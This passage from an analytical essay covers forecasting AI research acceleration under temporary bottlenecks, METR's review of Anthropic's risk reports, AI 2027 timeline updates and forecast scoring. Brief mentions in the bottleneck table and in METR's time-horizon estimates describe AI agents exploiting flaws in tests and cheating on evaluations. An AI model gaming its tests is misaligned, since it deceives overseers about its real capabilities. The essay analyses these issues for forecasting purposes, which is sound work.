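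The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described the survey as a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic then asked those five, but not the other eleven, to clarify what they meant.

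Following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 20 out of 100 people think a model is ready, the other 80 don't, and a tenth of each group ticks the wrong box. The first count is 26, with 18 correct answers and 8 mistakes. Follow-up interviews with those 26 remove the 8 mistakes but don't find the two people who wrongly ticked "unlikely", so the final count is 18 instead of 20. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

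One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this a significant problem with how the company presented its evidence and expected Anthropic to correct it. With only fifteen direct answers, the survey could also easily have missed a minority view.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and months of public use had produced no credible claim that it had. METR also pointed out that progress could speed up greatly without full automation. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, research could go far faster, and human judgement could be the bottleneck. A survey about replacing a whole researcher wouldn't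 show the speedup or the bottleneck.

METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and details of how long each person had used the model. A forecaster looking for bottlenecks would also want to ask what staff had spent the most time waiting for in the past week.

### What "not yet by a factor of 2" left out

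The wording of the August 2026 report caused a different problem. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

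A reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed an overall speed-up of 1.5. In Greenblatt's formulas, that requires a labour speed-up of 2.8, while 1.97 requires 5.1. The public sentence was consistent with both overall speed-ups, so an outsider could have badly misjudged how much faster Anthropic's staff were working.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure was just as hard to interpret. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt asks whether the figure was the company's official view and what exactly it measured. If staff did everything four times faster, his formulas give an overall speed-up of 1.76. If they only coded four times faster, and coding used to take half their time, Cobb-Douglas gives a labour speed-up of 2 and an overall speed-up of 1.31.

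The threshold also changed between the two risk reports, so a forecaster can't treat them as successive readings of one indicator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes the change in its list of policy changes. The February survey was about replacing an entry-level researcher. The newer threshold, as Cotra summarises it, applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

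The phrase "observes or expects" also matters. In its amended S-1 filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current ones. The announcement therefore doesn't give outsiders a new measurement of past progress.

### What redaction removes

METR has seen far more than outsiders can. According to a list that Mowshowitz quotes, the data METR received for its October assessment included compute figures, benchmark scores, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa adds that METR learned when each model became available to most employees. For a model the company never released, this date is the best substitute for a release date, and it helps show whether the time between generations is shrinking. METR didn't ask to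 try the unreleased models and had no access to them.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

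Anthropic's reason is plausible. If a rival learned that more processors had stopped helping and better evaluation had doubled the number of useful results, it would know where to spend its money. But the evidence most useful for finding a bottleneck is therefore the most likely to stay secret. The redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders know that METR found no obvious bottleneck but can't check which ones it considered or how closely it examined them.

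The terms of METR's access have improved. During the February review, Anthropic could veto publication, although it didn't do so or redact anything. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. For the August review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

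Even a good review may be published only after a short stall has ended. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's mid-July models on November 5, sixteen weeks later, so a two-month shortage that began in July would have ended before outsiders could read about it.

Outsiders should therefore infer very little from hearing nothing. Suppose a laboratory that is short of compute reveals the shortage only one time in ten, and a laboratory with enough compute never falsely appears to be short. Hearing nothing should then lower an outsider's estimate of the probability of a shortage only from 30% to 28%.

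## Putting temporary stalls into a forecast

An outsider who still sees a 28% chance of a hidden compute shortage can't express it as a single growth rate. A sequence of regimes has room for it. For each likely bottleneck, the forecaster estimates when it will bind, how fast progress will go meanwhile, how long relief will take and what will bind next. These guesses are a reasonable start:

| Bottleneck | What would make it bind | Speed meanwhile | Time to relief | Likely next |
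|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Agents improve faster than processors arrive | 50–80% | Weeks to reassign, a quarter to rent, longer to build | Evaluation |
| Waiting time | All other work gets several times faster | 50–80% | One model generation, if managers accept shorter runs | Experiment compute |
| Coordination | The number of agents jumps | 70–90% | Weeks | Experiment compute |
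| Evaluation | New agents exploit flaws in the tests | 30–70% | Weeks to repair a judge, months to write new tests | Review and merging |
| Data | A large dataset turns out to be faulty | 70–95% | Weeks to months | Evaluation |
| Review and merging | Agents write more than people can check | 80–95% | Months | Systems for storing and testing code |

The speeds are percentages of the normal pace between stalls, including any acceleration from AI. Nobody has measured these speeds. The figure for review is high because Anthropic's progress kept accelerating while review was a bottleneck there.

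Here is one possible sequence for a milestone that is 24 months away at normal speed:

| Months | What sets the pace | Speed | Normal months of progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | No single bottleneck | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 7–15 | Experiment compute | 50% | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 16–18 | Evaluation, after new processors triple the number of experiments | 67% | 2 | 12.5 |
| 19 onwards | No single bottleneck | 100% | 11.5 | 24 |

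The laboratory reaches the milestone after 29.5 months, 5.5 months late.

### How much time a stall costs

Suppose progress runs at a fraction *f* of normal speed for *T* months. The laboratory makes *fT* months' worth of normal progress in that time, so it ends up behind by

delay = *T* × (1 − *f*).

Nine months at half speed delay any milestone reached after the stall by four and a half months. A milestone reached during the stall slips by less. One that was two months away when the stall began takes four months at half speed, so it arrives two months late.

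The formula also works when progress is accelerating, as long as its speed depends only on how good the current models are. The laboratory then goes through the same steps during a stall, but more slowly. In the calculation by Chan, Winter and colleagues, for example, nine months at half speed would delay the tenfold pace from about month 17 to month 21.5.

Adding a stall's length to the forecast date is less accurate when inputs grow on a fixed schedule. If processors keep arriving during the stall, research is faster afterwards and the laboratory makes up some of the time. If growth in compute is about to slow, the laboratory can lose more time than the stall itself lasts. Suppose normal speed will halve after month 24. A 4.5-month stall then pushes the last 4.5 months of work into the slow period, where it takes nine months. AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives slower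 growth in compute and staff as one reason its late dates are so spread out.

### When progress can catch up

A laboratory can recover some of the time lost to a stall by working through its backlog of sound results. Suppose a shortage of reviewers halves the rate at which a laboratory adopts confirmed improvements for nine months. When the shortage ends, 4.5 months' worth of improvements is waiting. If the laboratory then adopts improvements at 1.5 times the normal rate, it clears the backlog in another nine months and is back on schedule.

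That is the best case. If a third of the waiting improvements duplicate or conflict with newer ones, the laboratory recovers three months and stays 1.5 months behind. It has also done nine months of research with worse models than it would otherwise have had, so it has probably found fewer improvements.

A compute shortage leaves a backlog of untested ideas, which is worth less because most of them will fail and the laboratory can catch up on testing only if the new capacity exceeds what it needs for current work.

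A stall in evaluation leaves no backlog of sound results, because the laboratory doesn't know which of its results are sound. In the earlier example, 65 changes passed a single weak test, but only 16 of them helped. Once the laboratory has a better test, it has to recheck all 65 and remove the useless ones it has already merged, along with any later work that relied on them. If this stops other progress for two months, a nine-month stall at half speed delays progress by 6.5 months instead of 4.5. A laboratory that saved its trained models can score them again with the new test, which takes much less compute than repeating the experiments.

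### A forecast with two possible stalls

Take the same milestone, 24 months away at normal speed, and two stalls that might happen first:

- A compute shortage has a 40% chance of happening. It would last 12 months at half speed and cost six months.
- An evaluation failure has a 30% chance. It would last six months at a third of normal speed and cost four months.

If the two are independent and don't overlap, there are four outcomes:

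| Outcome | Probability | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | month 24 |
| Evaluation only | 18% | month 28 |
| Compute only | 28% | month 30 |
| Both | 12% | month 34 |

The mean is 27.6 months. A forecaster who uses one average rate would predict that date, although none of the four outcomes falls on it.

Real forecasts also allow for uncertainty about the normal speed. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10% lower than expected, as expected, or 10% higher. Applying the same uncertainty to the average rate gives a fair comparison:

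| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | By month 24 | After month 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average rate | 25.1 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Two possible stalls | 21.8 | 27.8 | 32.7 | 28% | 21% |

The medians are almost the same, but the range is about twice as wide when the forecast includes the stalls. Someone who needs to be ready for the milestone would care most about the 28% chance that it comes within two years, which the average rate doesn't show.

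The average-rate forecaster could widen the range, but would still have trouble updating it once a stall began. Suppose the compute shortage starts after six months. Anyone who extrapolates from the new pace expects the remaining 18 months of work to take 36 months, and moves the date to month 42. The regime forecaster moves it to month 30, or about month 31 after allowing for a possible evaluation failure.

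### If the bottlenecks overlap

Suppose the evaluation failure happens entirely within the compute shortage. If the tighter bottleneck alone sets the pace, the laboratory spends six months at a third of normal speed and six at half. The delay is seven months, whereas adding the two stalls' separate delays would give ten. If the losses multiply, the laboratory works at a sixth of normal speed during the six-month overlap, and the delay is eight months.

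The two stalls may also share a cause. For example, a new generation of agents could propose far more experiments than the processors can run and also exploit the tests. Suppose this raises the chance of both stalls from 12% to 25%, while each keeps its own overall probability:

| | Neither | One | Both | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one after the other | 42% | 46% | 12%, at month 34 | 27.6 |
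| Independent, overlapping | 42% | 46% | 12%, at month 31 | 27.2 |
| Shared cause, one after the other | 55% | 20% | 25%, at month 34 | 27.6 |
| Shared cause, overlapping | 55% | 20% | 25%, at month 31 | 26.9 |

When stalls happen one after another, a shared cause makes both very early and very late outcomes more likely without changing the mean. If the stalls overlap in time, the late outcomes come sooner.

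Some bottlenecks can't overlap. If evaluation has spare capacity until new processors arrive, the evaluation stall starts only after the compute shortage ends, so the forecaster has to add the full delays.

### AI 2027 and the models that followed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI automating all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The model behind it treated labour as the only input to software progress and implicitly assumed that improvements wouldn't get harder to find.

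AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it in December 2025. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Of those five years, about one came from adding experiment compute, another from slower growth in compute and staff, two from a smaller benefit from AI before it can do all the coding, and the last from other settings.

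The new model can slow down when compute is scarce, but it doesn't model stalls separately. It also leaves out data shortages. Partly for that reason, Lifland moved his own median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. Adding a year and a half to every outcome gives the same average delay as a 30% chance of a five-year delay, but the resulting forecasts are very different.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came closer to a forecast with regimes. They added the time needed to train new models, which they had overlooked. Halstead reasoned that they had probably missed other sequential steps, so he gave a 25% chance that the period from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would have to last at least six months. In a simulation where this period took two months, his rule would add four months a quarter of the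 time. If the period already took a year, the rule would add nothing.

The group's forecast dates had already begun to move earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Then METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. They tried to find out which assumption had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

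All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
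| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The three extrapolations contain no stalls. Nine months of progress at half speed, starting in January 2027, would move the September date to mid-January 2028. That delay matters to anyone planning for 2027, but the choice of extrapolation method changes the date by well over a year. A forecaster should therefore put at least as much work into estimating the normal speed of progress as into estimating the stalls.

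### A compute slowdown that never ends

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. In its model, algorithms improve only through experiment compute, and the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the paper concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

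Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. In a forecast that uses these projections, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take people a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80% of the time at these tasks arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

Harder milestones slip further because more of the work remains when the slowdown begins. An invented example shows how much depends on whether it ends. Speed halves after three years, either for good or for two years:

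| Time to milestone at normal speed | Delay if the slowdown never ends | Delay if it lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | none |
| 4 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 7 years | 1 year |

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute keeps growing at its slower rate after 2030, so their seven-year delay comes from a lasting slowdown rather than a temporary stall. If extra compute brought smaller and smaller gains, the delays would be longer, and the milestone for week-long tasks would slip by seven years instead of two.

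The forecast's main weakness is its treatment of labour. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still lowers growth in the time horizon by about 45%. But that calculation uses 1.6-fold annual growth in OpenAI's staff and leaves out the agents, whose work is growing much faster. In the main model, a laboratory whose compute had grown fourfold a year could double its pace of progress only if its compute grew sixteenfold a year. Anthropic nearly doubled its pace while its spending on compute grew about fourfold a year, so better use of labour probably contributed. The forecast is more useful as a warning about what happens if agents stop making up for scarce compute.

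### A human share that never reaches zero

In Tadepalli's October 2026 model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The model therefore has no date on which AI takes over all research, so the forecaster needs to know how fast that share shrinks.

Tadepalli uses the time horizon and the split of research work between short and long tasks to estimate how much of the work still needs people. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people do 20% of the work, one doubling cuts their share to about 8%. In his formula, that raises the ceiling on research effort from 62 to about 640 times what the staff could do alone.

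The time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, so with fixed compute a doubling would take a little over nine months. A stall caused by tasks that only people can do could therefore be short, if the remaining tasks aren't unusually hard to automate.

In 49% of his simulations, progress keeps accelerating on fixed compute and staff. He warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are too uncertain. In 37% of the simulations, the only obstacle is that running AI doesn't get cheaper fast enough, and in 7% it is the human share. Progress slows permanently in both groups, so a forecaster shouldn't treat these slowdowns as temporary stalls. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration lasts, which makes it the most useful of his inputs to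 measure.

### Naam's doubts and Clark's 2028

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the research loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress, but he also expects improvements to get harder to find and each step to need more resources. He is therefore arguing for diminishing returns rather than a temporary stall.

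In September, Naam saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November estimate for Anthropic weakens that part of his case. The rest doesn't depend on whether research has sped up, since a laboratory can double its pace with the help of more compute and still have a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

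Naam's more recent evidence comes from work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with the lengths that forecasts imply. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. *AI 2027*'s figures are more than 110 times too long for both.

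If task lengths double every four months, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress. But OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts from June to October, so the gap in months is widening. This is good evidence against assuming that AI can do month-long research projects as soon as a benchmark suggests it. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because AI can greatly speed up a project by doing many short tasks within it.

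Clark gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. He doesn't expect this in 2026, but thinks a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two. He bases this on how much of the engineering AI can already do, and is less sure that it can produce radically new ideas.

When Clark wrote in May 2026, his deadline was about 31 months away. If the milestone was 24 months away at normal speed, stalls could delay it by seven months without missing the deadline. The worked forecast with two possible stalls would give a 79% chance of meeting the deadline. His forecast is therefore compatible with ordinary stalls, but it would probably fail if AI couldn't choose good research directions.

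### Scoring the forecast

A forecast needs a precise definition before anyone can score it. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) asked whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress by how much more compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the new models. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and ten superforecasters, who have strong records on other topics, gave 8%.

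METR then asked them to suppose that AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. The same approach would work for bottlenecks, with forecasters giving one date if compute limits progress and another if it doesn't. A weakness of METR's definition is that it relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide when two models are equally good.

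The choice of measure can affect whether a forecast looks too optimistic or too cautious. Clark cites Ajeya Cotra's view that AI might do tasks of around 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of that figure, depending on how METR counted cheating.

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its forecasters to score it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. The scenario was too high on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, with 85% by mid-2025 against an actual 74.5%, and too low on OpenAI's revenue. (The coding prediction was slightly above the highest score that a model could probably get honestly.)

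Scoring a forecast by its average pace can hide a temporary stall, just as forecasting with an average pace can. The scenario, published in April 2025, put full coding automation 21 months away. Over the next 16 months, progress averaged 75% of the predicted pace, covering 12 months of the scenario and leaving nine. If the pace stays at 75%, those nine will take 12 months, until August 2027. But eight months at the predicted pace and an eight-month stall at half speed would have produced the same score. If the stall is over and the predicted pace resumes, the remaining nine months will end in May 2027.

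The average also mixes different measures. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research speed had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who tracked only the average would have missed both the shortfall and the reversal.

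Scoring each input separately also shows which ones to fix. A comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of older forecasts by Cotra and Davidson. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%.

A fair assessment of a scenario also has to account for whether it was meant as a median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as closer to an 80th-percentile fast outcome than to the team's median, so actual progress should usually be slower than the scenario.

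Most other recent forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026 were also too low. As of mid-2026, *AI 2027* had instead erred by predicting changes too soon, since China had not merged its AI projects and American laboratories were less secure than the scenario predicted.

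For forecasts of dates, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Here are the two forecasts from the worked example:

| The milestone arrives | One average rate | Two possible stalls |
|---|---|---|
| By month 24 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| Between months 24 and 31 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| After month 31 | 2.00 | 0.96 |

If the milestone arrives on a date in the middle, the average-rate forecast looks perfect, so one milestone isn't enough to tell which method is better. Scoring each stall separately is more informative. Suppose the compute shortage happens and lasts 12 months, but progress continues at 90% of normal speed. The forecaster was right about the length and gave the shortage a reasonable probability, but expected a six-month delay when the actual delay was only 1.2 months. The next forecast should assume that a shortage slows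 progress less.

Intermediate predictions allow this kind of scoring before the final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says more precise intermediate predictions would have been better.

### Common errors

- Forecasters treat a shortage as permanent because they extrapolate from its worst months. In the worked example, this moved the date from month 30 to month 42.
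- They assume that relief is immediate. If a laboratory orders processors when a shortage begins and waits nine months at half speed for them, the order doesn't prevent the 4.5-month delay.
- They count past stalls twice. A historical average already includes them, so adding another stall to a forecast based on that average makes it too slow.
- They compare a stall with the wrong pace. If AI has doubled a laboratory's speed and a shortage cuts it back to the old level, *f* is one half, even though progress looks normal by the standards of 2024.
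- They stop at the first bottleneck, although relieving it may only expose the next.
- They change the normal speed every time a stall starts or ends. It should change only when progress between stalls turns out faster or slower than expected.
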